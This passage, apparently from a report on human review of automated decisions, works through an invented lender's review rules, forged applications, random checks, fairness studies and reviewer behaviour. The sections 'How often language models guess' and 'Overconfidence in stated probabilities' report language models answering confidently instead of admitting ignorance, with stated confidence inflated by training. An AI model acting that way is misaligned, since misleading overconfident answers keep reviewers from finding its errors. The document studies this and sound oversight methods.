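Organisations that do not want to assign a monetary value to errors can set a separate limit for each kind. In the fraud system from *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, managers choose the largest acceptable share of automatic approvals that are fraudulent and of automatic blocks that are legitimate. The random checks have to indicate that both limits are met, so a low error rate on approvals cannot make up for a high one on blocks.

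Suppose the invented lender accepted defaults on up to 5% of automatic approvals and mistakes in up to 25% of automatic denials. It could automate group D, where 20% of denials are wrongful, and groups A and B, where together 4.7% of borrowers default. Reviewers would read only the 1,500 files in group C. But if the lender lowered the default limit from 5% to 4.5%, it could no longer automate group B, and its staff would have 4,000 files to read in the time they have for 2,500.

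## Errors the model is sure of

Ranking files by expected loss works only if the scores are roughly right. Even calibrated scores leave some confident errors, such as the 100 defaults that the hypothetical lender expects in group A, but the lender can plan for those. A much worse problem arises if group A's predicted risk of 2% is too low, because the lender then takes on far more risk than it has priced in and can't tell from the scores.

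### How a model becomes confident and wrong

A model may rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in past data but wasn't the reason for it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need the diagnosis because they may be untreated. Selecting low-confidence outputs for review may miss these patients, because the model treats the missing tube as evidence that there is no fluid.

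Missing data can also leave a model confident in a wrong answer. If an applicant has almost no credit history, a good confidence score falls and a person reviews the file. But if the model never uses a relevant fact, the score doesn't fall when that fact is missing. For example, the model can't distinguish an applicant who has just been told they will lose their job from an otherwise identical colleague who hasn't. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* calls the lack of credit history a case of structural uncertainty and the unknown job loss a case of contextual uncertainty.

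Changed conditions also create contextual uncertainty. A model trained on years of steady employment may stay confident through a sudden recession or a pandemic. Developers might try to solve this by training a second model to spot the cases the first will get badly wrong. In the same paper's data on film ratings, the change that affected the first model also weakened the second, whose AUROC fell from about 0.71 on its training data to about 0.62 on new data.

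Finally, people can deliberately give the model false information. When someone submits a forged payslip, the score may be accurate for the person described on the form, but that person doesn't exist. Forgers can also submit several versions and reuse whichever one the lender approves fastest.

Outcome-based review can catch confident errors that lead to denial, such as a refusal caused by a mistyped income. A lender that reviews only denials will miss confident errors that lead to approval, such as accepting a forged document, and so will a lender that reviews only low-confidence outputs.

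### A hundred forged applications

Suppose the invented lender receives 100 forged applications on top of its usual 10,000. The forgers know what a safe borrower looks like, so the model gives each application a 2% default risk, and all 100 borrowers default. Group A grows to 5,100 applications, and its default rate rises from 2% to 3.9%. At $4,000 each, the forgeries cost the lender $400,000, as much as all the other defaults in group A.

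The lender's 2,500 reviews find none of the forgeries. Outcome-based review misses them because it covers only denials. Reviewing the files closest to the 20% threshold uses up the budget on groups B and C. Ranking by expected loss places the forgeries, at an expected $80 each, below every file outside group A. Learned deferral would do no better unless the lender had already identified similar forgeries in its past cases.

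A random check of 500 files from group A would include about 10 forgeries, usually between 4 and 16. If reviewers recognise them all, the lender avoids about $39,000 in losses. Stopping the ordinary defaults in the sample saves about another $39,000, for a total of about $78,000. The same 500 reviews would have saved $200,000 if spent on group B, so the check costs the lender about $122,000 in missed savings.

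Random checks are therefore a poor way to correct individual errors, and their value lies in what the lender learns from them. If the ten forgeries share an employer's name or a payslip template, staff can search for the other 90, which would otherwise cost the lender about $360,000. A smaller check of 150 files might be enough to reveal the problem. It has a 95% chance of including at least one forgery, and the lender gives up about $36,000 that it would have saved by reviewing other files.

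Random selection is also harder for people who study the system to evade. A forger who knows that the lender never reviews files with a score of 2% can aim for that score, but can't predict which files the lender will draw at random.

### How often language models guess

Language models make confident errors when they answer a question instead of admitting that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests for this with 3,000 factual questions. The company asks each model every question once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It then takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

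The rate varies widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The guessing rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. The company's other scores give a rough estimate of how many are wrong. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The last two columns below ignore partial answers.

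| Model | Guessing rate | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Share of its answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly of the three models, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. If an organisation sends a question to a person only when the model declines to answer, the guessing rate determines what share of the questions the model can't answer will be reviewed. A person would see most of the questions Carbon can't answer, but at most half of those Opus 5.5 can't answer.

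The guessing rate is a much weaker guide to whether a separate confidence score would work. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right has a guessing rate of 100%, the worst possible. But if it reports 95% confidence in the right answers and 40% in the wrong ones, a person who checks the 30 least confident answers will find every mistake. A second model declines 28 of the 30 questions it can't answer and gets the other two wrong, for a guessing rate of 7%. If it reports 95% confidence in every answer it gives, reviewers can't use its score to find those two mistakes.

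The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that relies on a model's refusals should test them again whenever the vendor updates the model.

### Overconfidence in stated probabilities

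Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for the probability that their answers to six sets of questions were right. The study followed a plan registered in advance. The models reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. More confident answers were still much more likely to be right, so the scores were useful for ranking answers.

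The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they predicted a person's lifespan from their sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the prediction was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they reported 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and falls too little as a task gets harder.

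If an organisation sets one review threshold for all its cases and fits it on easy questions, too many errors will escape review when the questions become harder. Reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary chat models in the lifespan test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer with 90% confidence adds 0.81, while one with 25% confidence adds only about 0.06. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always reported 25%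 would score 0.1875 on average, and lower scores are better.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities, and its more confident answers were more often right. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and placed nearly all its answers either near 25% or above 80%. It was a recent release, so a newer model doesn't necessarily give better confidence scores.

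Results are worse on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could tell which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mostly indicated which model had produced it. This is a single, unusual task, but an organisation could easily have an unusual task too.

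Part of the problem may be that models assign too much confidence to their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer when it is presented as the model's own and when it is presented as a user's. Some wrong answers got close to 0% when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's. An organisation could try presenting the answer as someone else's before asking the model for a probability, although the study found that confidence scores generally did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

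Training may also distort models' stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work, including a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. The paper also finds a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models that is almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. This fits with Alves and Vermeersch, whose best scorer used the model's internal state. A vendor could use such a signal, but customers who see only the model's text could not.

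### Who is left with the confident errors

A confidence threshold can raise overall accuracy and still leave one group with a large share of the errors. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a known spurious cue. As the models set aside more low-confidence cases, their average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five datasets. For the group on which a model had been least accurate, accuracy rose much less or fell.

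In one dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model set aside half of all cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. In another dataset, a model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and gender was a misleading cue. Setting cases aside lowered the worst group's accuracy there, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

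Suppose a model decides 100 cases from each of two groups, and half of its 20 least confident decisions in each group are wrong.

| | Right at first | Right among the 80 decisions it keeps | Errors left after perfect review of the other 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 80 of 100 | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 10, down from 20 |
| Group 2 | 40 of 100 | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 50, down from 60 |

The gap in accuracy grows from 40 to 50 percentage points among automated decisions. Human review corrects ten errors in each group, so it leaves nobody worse off, but it halves group 1's errors and removes only a sixth of group 2's. The model makes most of group 2's errors with high confidence, so no reviewer sees them.

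Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before setting any cases aside. Confidence thresholds then improved accuracy for all groups. This method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

Later work has mostly supported the warning. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), setting aside uncertain cases improved income predictions, but the share of high earners the model missed still differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the widest gap between white men and black women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a different problem. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little data, so members of those groups would go to human review more often, which could mean a fairer decision or just a longer wait.

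Some researchers have designed methods that set aside similar shares of each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that fairness tests typically cover only broad groups and can miss small subgroups. It proposes withholding a decision only when the data rule out both possible answers as unfair to a subgroup, rather than whenever confidence is low.

The effect is not universal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies software that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly. When the software set aside about 20% of predictions overall, it set aside 19–22% for every gender category and close to 20% at every level of ability. The share rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger years to 22–29% in the older ones. But equal shares do not guarantee equal accuracy. In the invented example, the model sets aside exactly 20% of each group and the accuracy gap still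 widens.

### What each rule lets an operator learn

A review rule also determines which mistakes the organisation can discover. If a lender reviews only low-confidence outputs, it never checks whether the high-confidence ones are right. If it reviews only denials, it discovers bad approvals only when borrowers default.

| Source of information | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
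| Review of every denial | Those the reviewer recognises | None |
| Uncertainty-based review | Only those with low confidence | Only those with low confidence |
| Appeals by refused applicants | Only those that applicants contest | None |
| Repayment records | None | Yes, but months or years later |
| Random checks | An estimate for all denials | An estimate for all approvals |

Refused applicants are the hardest to learn about because the lender never sees whether they would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that a lender that tests its model only on accepted borrowers will overestimate how well it works, since these are the applicants the model rated safest. They could measure the problem because they had data from a lender that had approved some loans at random. Adding refused applicants to the training data, with guesses about whether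 they would have repaid, improved the model only modestly. Correcting the test by including refused applicants and prior estimates of their repayment was more useful. Using the corrected test to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

Human review can make the problem worse. If a loan officer overrules the model because of a court judgment that is not in the model's data, accepted and refused applicants will differ in ways the data do not record. Lenders can limit this by recording the reason for each override.

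A reviewer who checks a random sample of denials can only give an opinion about who would have repaid. To observe repayment, the lender has to approve some of these applicants at random, which is expensive in the riskiest group. Each loan in group D loses $3,000 on average, so 40 loans would cost about $120,000. From those loans, the lender could estimate the group's default rate to within about 12 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the predicted 80% from 60%. Below 60%, reviewing group D would save more than reviewing group B. The same experiment in group C would cost only $20,000.

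### How many random checks are enough

Random checks can estimate both error rates if the lender draws approvals and denials separately. If it checks n files and finds that a share p of them are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With the forgeries included, the lender approves 7,600 applications, of which 450 are errors (5.9%), and denies 2,500, of which 1,250 are errors (50%). Suppose it checks 250 of each and the reviewers are always right. It would estimate the wrongful denial rate to within about 6 percentage points and the wrongful approval rate to within about 3. In files, that is 1,250 wrongful denials, give or take 155, and 450 wrongful approvals, give or take 220. The estimate for approvals is less precise relative to its size because the errors are rarer.

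Finding and measuring very rare errors takes much larger samples. If one approval in 1,000 contains a certain kind of fraud, a check of 500 files will probably find none. When a check of n files finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 0.6% for 500 files. The lender needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and more than 15,000 to estimate the rate to within half its value. At 500 checks a month, the larger sample would take about two and a half years, and the fraudsters would probably have changed their methods by then.

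The lender can make better use of its checks by sampling more heavily where errors would do most harm. For example, it might check 1 in 5 large loans and 1 in 50 small ones. To estimate total errors, it then counts each error found in a large loan as 5 and each error found in a small loan as 50. Social networks can likewise sample more heavily from posts that many people see, and Meta samples views of content to estimate how common violations are.

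All these estimates depend on reviewers recognising errors. If they notice only half of the forgeries, a check of 500 files from group A will find about five instead of ten, and the lender will think there are half as many forgeries as there really are. The lender can estimate the share they miss by mixing some known forgeries into the files and counting how many the reviewers catch.

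## How reviewers behave under each rule

Reviewers who overlook forgeries in a random check will also overlook errors in the files that a review rule sends them. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

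Automation bias leaves the machine's errors uncorrected, but reviewers can also distrust the machine too much and add new errors by overruling correct outputs. Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that judges in several parts of the US frequently detain defendants whom a risk tool recommended for release.

### Green's case against human oversight

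Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the software, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all these policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research contradicts this. For example, London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which many policies recommend, can make people trust wrong outputs more.

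The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine.

Green also thinks that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a bad algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

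The EDPS agrees that oversight is often a token gesture but thinks organisations can improve it. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), it says reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Some well-known failures did not meet these conditions. In Poland, advisers at job centres were formally allowed to change an algorithm's classification of unemployed people, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. That case doesn't show how reviewers with better support would have done.

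Good intentions may be the hardest condition for reviewers to meet. In the European Commission's Joint Research Centre's experiments on hiring and lending, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Green accepts that better design and training could probably improve oversight somewhat, and notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. His argument is also weaker when a refused applicant brings facts that the algorithm lacked. Much of his evidence comes from people who had an algorithm's advice on every case, whereas a review rule can select the cases where people are likely to help.

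### A fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026) measured how much people help at each level of AI confidence. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the internet, and most saw a calibrated probability that the statement was true from the language model GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy, and learned the right answer after each statement.

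In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always seeing the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But when the AI gave a 50% chance that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than a coin toss. When it gave an 81% chance, they were right about 79% of the time, slightly worse than if they had followed it.

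Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. Yet they gave the AI's prediction too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underuse of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so training that helps one group of reviewers may not help another.

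The researchers used these results to predict the best way to divide the work. They then tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants, who made 80,000 judgements. The table also includes full automation for comparison, and its times count automated statements as taking no time.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Nothing | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
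| People | Its exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the average for the statements they receive | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Its exact probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI | – | 73.3% | None |

The best policy is a form of uncertainty-based review. The AI decides when it estimates the chance that a statement is true at below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest after seeing its estimate. This was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people judge every statement with the AI's help, and took less than half the time. Hiding the exact probability made no significant difference, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right cases for people to review.

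These results support Green on confident predictions, where human judgement made things worse, but not on uncertain ones, where people did better than the AI. The participants were amateurs, though, and they learned the correct answer seconds after each decision, which few loan officers do. AI predictions can also reduce people's effort more in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which more precise AI predictions cut effort by nearly 40% and less precise ones led to better decisions.

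### Showing loan specialists a simpler signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether loan specialists decide better when the AI's signal is coarsened, meaning that its continuous score is replaced with a few categories. They recruited 149 US specialists with an average of 12 years of experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided 50 real loan applications, ten with each type of signal in the table below. The specialists earned 10 cents for every decision that matched whether the borrower had repaid on time.

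| AI signal | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% |
| Exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability is above 70% | 66.6% |

The message about the 50% threshold worked best, and specialists who saw it decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact probability. A specialist who sees a 55% chance of repayment may refuse the loan, even though the payment scheme rewards approving it. A plain "yes" groups that applicant with one who has a 95% chance, which encourages approval. The threshold was 50% because both errors cost the same in the experiment. By the same reasoning, the invented lender should tell its officers whether the default risk is above 20%.

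Even with the best signal, the specialists did worse than the AI alone, which would have been right 82% of the time. They saw simplified applications and had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the experiment leaves out a major reason for having loan officers. A simpler signal may not help in other tasks, since the fact-checkers did about equally well whether they saw one of three possible probabilities or an exact one.

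Under outcome-based review, reviewers know that the system refused everyone in the queue. This may encourage them to uphold the refusals, which helps when the refusals are correct but does harm when they are wrong.

### Reviewing only denials

A reviewer who sees only denials can err by upholding a wrongful denial or by reversing a correct one. How often they make each error may depend on how common wrongful denials are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when targets were common. In one of its studies, individuals missed over half the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Pooling more people's judgements didn't solve this, because the majority verdict is wrong when most people miss a target.

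Participants in the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, doing worse on whichever type was more common. A difference between the two tasks may explain the conflicting results, so a lender can't assume either pattern and needs to test its own reviewers.

Half of the invented lender's denials are wrongful, so its reviewers see errors often. If the lender improved its model, wrongful denials would become rarer, and reviewers might miss a larger share of them. Random checks of safe-looking approvals already have this problem. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. At that rate, reviewers checking 500 random files from group A would catch about three of the ten forgeries.

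Reviewers in lending also get one-sided feedback. An officer may hear about a reversed denial that ends in default, but never about an upheld denial that was wrongful. Over time, officers could learn to uphold denials.

### Reviewing only uncertain cases

Under uncertainty-based review, people get the cases where the model is most uncertain, and they often find those cases hard too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's best guess was right on exactly half. Without seeing that guess, people were right on 66% of the photographs that the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong.

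In the wider collection, individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time. They were different people, and most of their photographs were easier, but the gap shows why an organisation shouldn't predict how well reviewers will do on uncertain cases from how well they do on ordinary ones.

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy overall. When people saw only the guess and it was wrong, they were right 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

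Deferral messages can also push reviewers towards one kind of error. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, each needing its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The results below cover only the conditions for which the second group would see this message.

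| | No AI | All AI predictions shown | AI defers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians had to acknowledge that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition, but some may still have read it that way. They could also see predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away. A loan officer could similarly assume that an applicant's income was fine if the software flagged their debts and deferred on their income.

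Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

Reviewing only hard cases could also tire people, but short experiments are weak evidence about a full working day. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, people became faster, and possibly more accurate, after about 25 statements, but half of them finished within 44 minutes. Pressure to work quickly can make reviews worse even when reviewers aren't tired. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many staff processed the notices without proper review, partly because managers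 set volume targets.

Feedback is also harder to learn from in this queue. If an officer correctly judges that each of a group of applicants has a 30% risk of default, about three in ten of them will still default. The officer needs results from many similar loans to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

### What imperfect review is worth

Suppose the invented lender's reviewers reverse 40% of wrongful denials and 5% of correct ones. If they review all 2,500 denials, they fix 500 of the 1,250 wrongful ones and wrongly reverse about 63 of the 1,250 correct ones. At $1,000 for each wrongful denial and $4,000 for each default, reviewing saves a net $250,000 before review costs, a fifth of what perfect reviewers would save. If each review costs $100, the lender breaks even.

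The saving comes entirely from group C, where reviewers correct 420 wrongful denials and wrongly overturn about 23 others, for a gain of $330,000. In group D they correct 80 and wrongly overturn 40, for a loss of $80,000. Reviewing group D would be worthwhile only if a wrongful denial did more than $2,000 of harm in total.

These reviewers are right on only 57% of the files in group C, below the 63% they would need to save money if they were equally accurate on wrongful and correct denials. They still save money because they rarely make the expensive mistake of reversing a correct denial. If they reversed 10% of correct denials instead of 5%, reviewing all the denials would save nothing, even before counting the cost of their time.

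The other ways of choosing files also send reviewers some approvals. Assume that they reverse 40% of wrongful approvals and 5% of correct ones.

| Files reviewed | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Saving before reviewers' time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All denials | 500 | 63 | $250,000 |
| Closest to the 20% threshold | 325 | 84 | $386,000 |
| Highest expected loss | 460 | 68 | $445,000 |

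Reviewing all denials fixes the most errors but saves the least money. This comparison assumes that reviewers do equally well in every queue, which the experiments give good reason to doubt. Ranking by expected loss would lose its advantage if reviewers in that queue caught fewer than about 27% of errors instead of 40%. A lender that knows only its reviewers' average accuracy can't tell which rule is better.

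A reviewer who upholds every decision adds no new errors but also corrects none of the system's. Colorado's law requires reviewers not to default to the system's output, but a lender can't tell from a list of upheld denials whether anyone looked at them carefully.

### Ways to improve review

Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic difference between specialists who gave an estimate before seeing all the information and those who gave one only afterwards. But they asked for a single estimate in only a tenth of cases, so they could have missed a small effect.

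When the queue contains only denials, reviewers know the system's decision before they open a file, so it is difficult for them to form their own judgment first. The lender could mix in some approved applications and hide the decisions. This would use some of the review budget, but the approved files could also serve as a random check on approvals. With uncertain cases, the lender can more easily withhold the model's guess and tell reviewers only that the model was unsure, as Bondi and colleagues did.

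Research that Green cites found that training helps with some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations can make reviewers less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their accuracy fell when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. Some agencies make staff justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks researchers should evaluate this requirement, which might prevent careless overrides but also makes disagreeing with the machine more work than agreeing.

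A lender can test its reviewers by planting cases whose correct answers it knows. In a random check, it can plant known forgeries. In a queue of denials, it can add old loans presented as denials, using repaid loans as wrongful denials and defaulted loans as correct ones. If reviewers reverse the denials on 40 of 100 repaid loans, the lender can estimate that they catch 40% of wrongful denials, give or take 10 percentage points. This estimate may be too high, because the lender approved all these borrowers and they may look safer than the people it refuses. In random checks, planted forgeries would also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert but could lead to more false alarms.

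The lender needs to include defaulted loans as well as repaid ones, because a reviewer who reverses every denial would catch all the wrongful denials. If reviewers reverse the denials of 5 out of 100 defaulted loans, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That is just small enough to distinguish their rate from the 10% at which reviewing all the denials would save nothing.

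## Evidence from lending

A lender can use planted cases to measure how well its own reviewers work. Researchers have used field experiments and real loan records to study whether people improve on lending models more generally. People may beat the model on an average application, on the applications it denies, or on those where its prediction is uncertain, and success on one does not imply success on the others. Outcome-based review depends on how well people judge the denials, while uncertainty-based review depends on how well they judge the uncertain cases.

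### How lenders route applications

In most US car lending, a dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, which compete for the loan. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes how a lender handles the application. Software weighs credit scores, income, debts, the age of the car and the size of the loan relative to the car's value. It approves applicants with clean records and stable finances and rejects those with bad records or heavy debts. It refers an application to a credit analyst if the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or if the data are incomplete or inconsistent, for example because the Social Security number doesn't match the address.

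The analyst sees only some of the factors behind the software's recommendation and judges the file independently, using the lender's guidelines. They can call the dealer to clear up an inconsistency, or ask for proof of an income that seems too high for the applicant's job. They can also approve the loan on conditions, such as a larger down payment, a cheaper car or a second person who shares the debt.

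This arrangement resembles uncertainty-based review with two thresholds, because the software decides the clear cases at both ends. Referring files with inconsistent data can also bring a mistyped income to a person's attention, even when the model would have confidently rejected the applicant. But if the data are consistent, nobody looks at an automatic rejection unless the lender also reviews its denials.

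Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, supply programs that return either "Accept" or "Caution". An underwriter has to assess each "Caution" application by hand. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, has a scorecard that returns "Accept" or "Refer", and a "Refer" also leads to manual underwriting. None of these programs can deny an application by itself, so a person considers every application that the software does not accept. This is close to outcome-based review before the decision takes effect.

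Car lenders differ greatly in how much they automate. In Khoei's data, which cover loans that lenders bundled and sold to investors, Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software. Nissan's finance company used people for more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank used people for all of them. Overall, the automated share barely changed between 2018 and 2022.

### Second looks at denials

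For decades, US banks have given denied mortgage applications a second review, mainly to prevent discrimination. ABA Banking Journal's *Give denied loans a second look* (1994) reported that regulators expected banks to adopt second-review programmes for applications that failed initial underwriting.

American Banker's *Your second review plan may need a second look* points out that many reviewers look for a way to make the loan to the applicant and hardly consider how the bank treated similar people. Suppose a bank tends to overlook one late payment for white applicants but not for black applicants. A reviewer who reads only the denied file sees a late payment and a refusal that follows the written policy. To notice the pattern, they would need to compare the file with approved ones, which a queue of denials does not contain.

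In Karlan and Zinman's South African experiment, a lender told its staff to reconsider randomly chosen applicants they had rejected. The lender refused half of its new applicants, for reasons including unconfirmed employment, suspected fraud and too much debt. It agreed to the experiment because senior managers thought branch staff were too strict. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* reports a sample of 787 rejected applicants.

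Managers told officers to follow the computer's instructions in every case, but officers approved only about half of the applicants it selected. Karlan and Zinman note that the officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. An ordinary second look comes with no instruction to approve, so officers with similar incentives might reverse even fewer denials. For second looks to have an effect, a bank may need to assign them to someone who did not make the first decision and does not lose money when a borrower defaults.

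Borrowers' credit scores were no worse 15 to 27 months after the experiment began. Together with the apparent profit on the extra loans, this suggests that the lender had been refusing people who would repay. The experiment is weaker evidence that reviewers can find those people, since the computer picked applicants at random and officers then dropped nearly half of them. It also can't show which of the two review rules works better, because it covered only marginal denials. Outcome-based review would select these because they are denials, and uncertainty-based review would select them because they are close calls.

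### Overriding the model's denials

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers could override refusals recommended by software, whereas the officers in South Africa reconsidered their own refusals. The company automated every decision from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. It did so partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more the software could charge risky borrowers, and partly because it wanted a broader range of customers.

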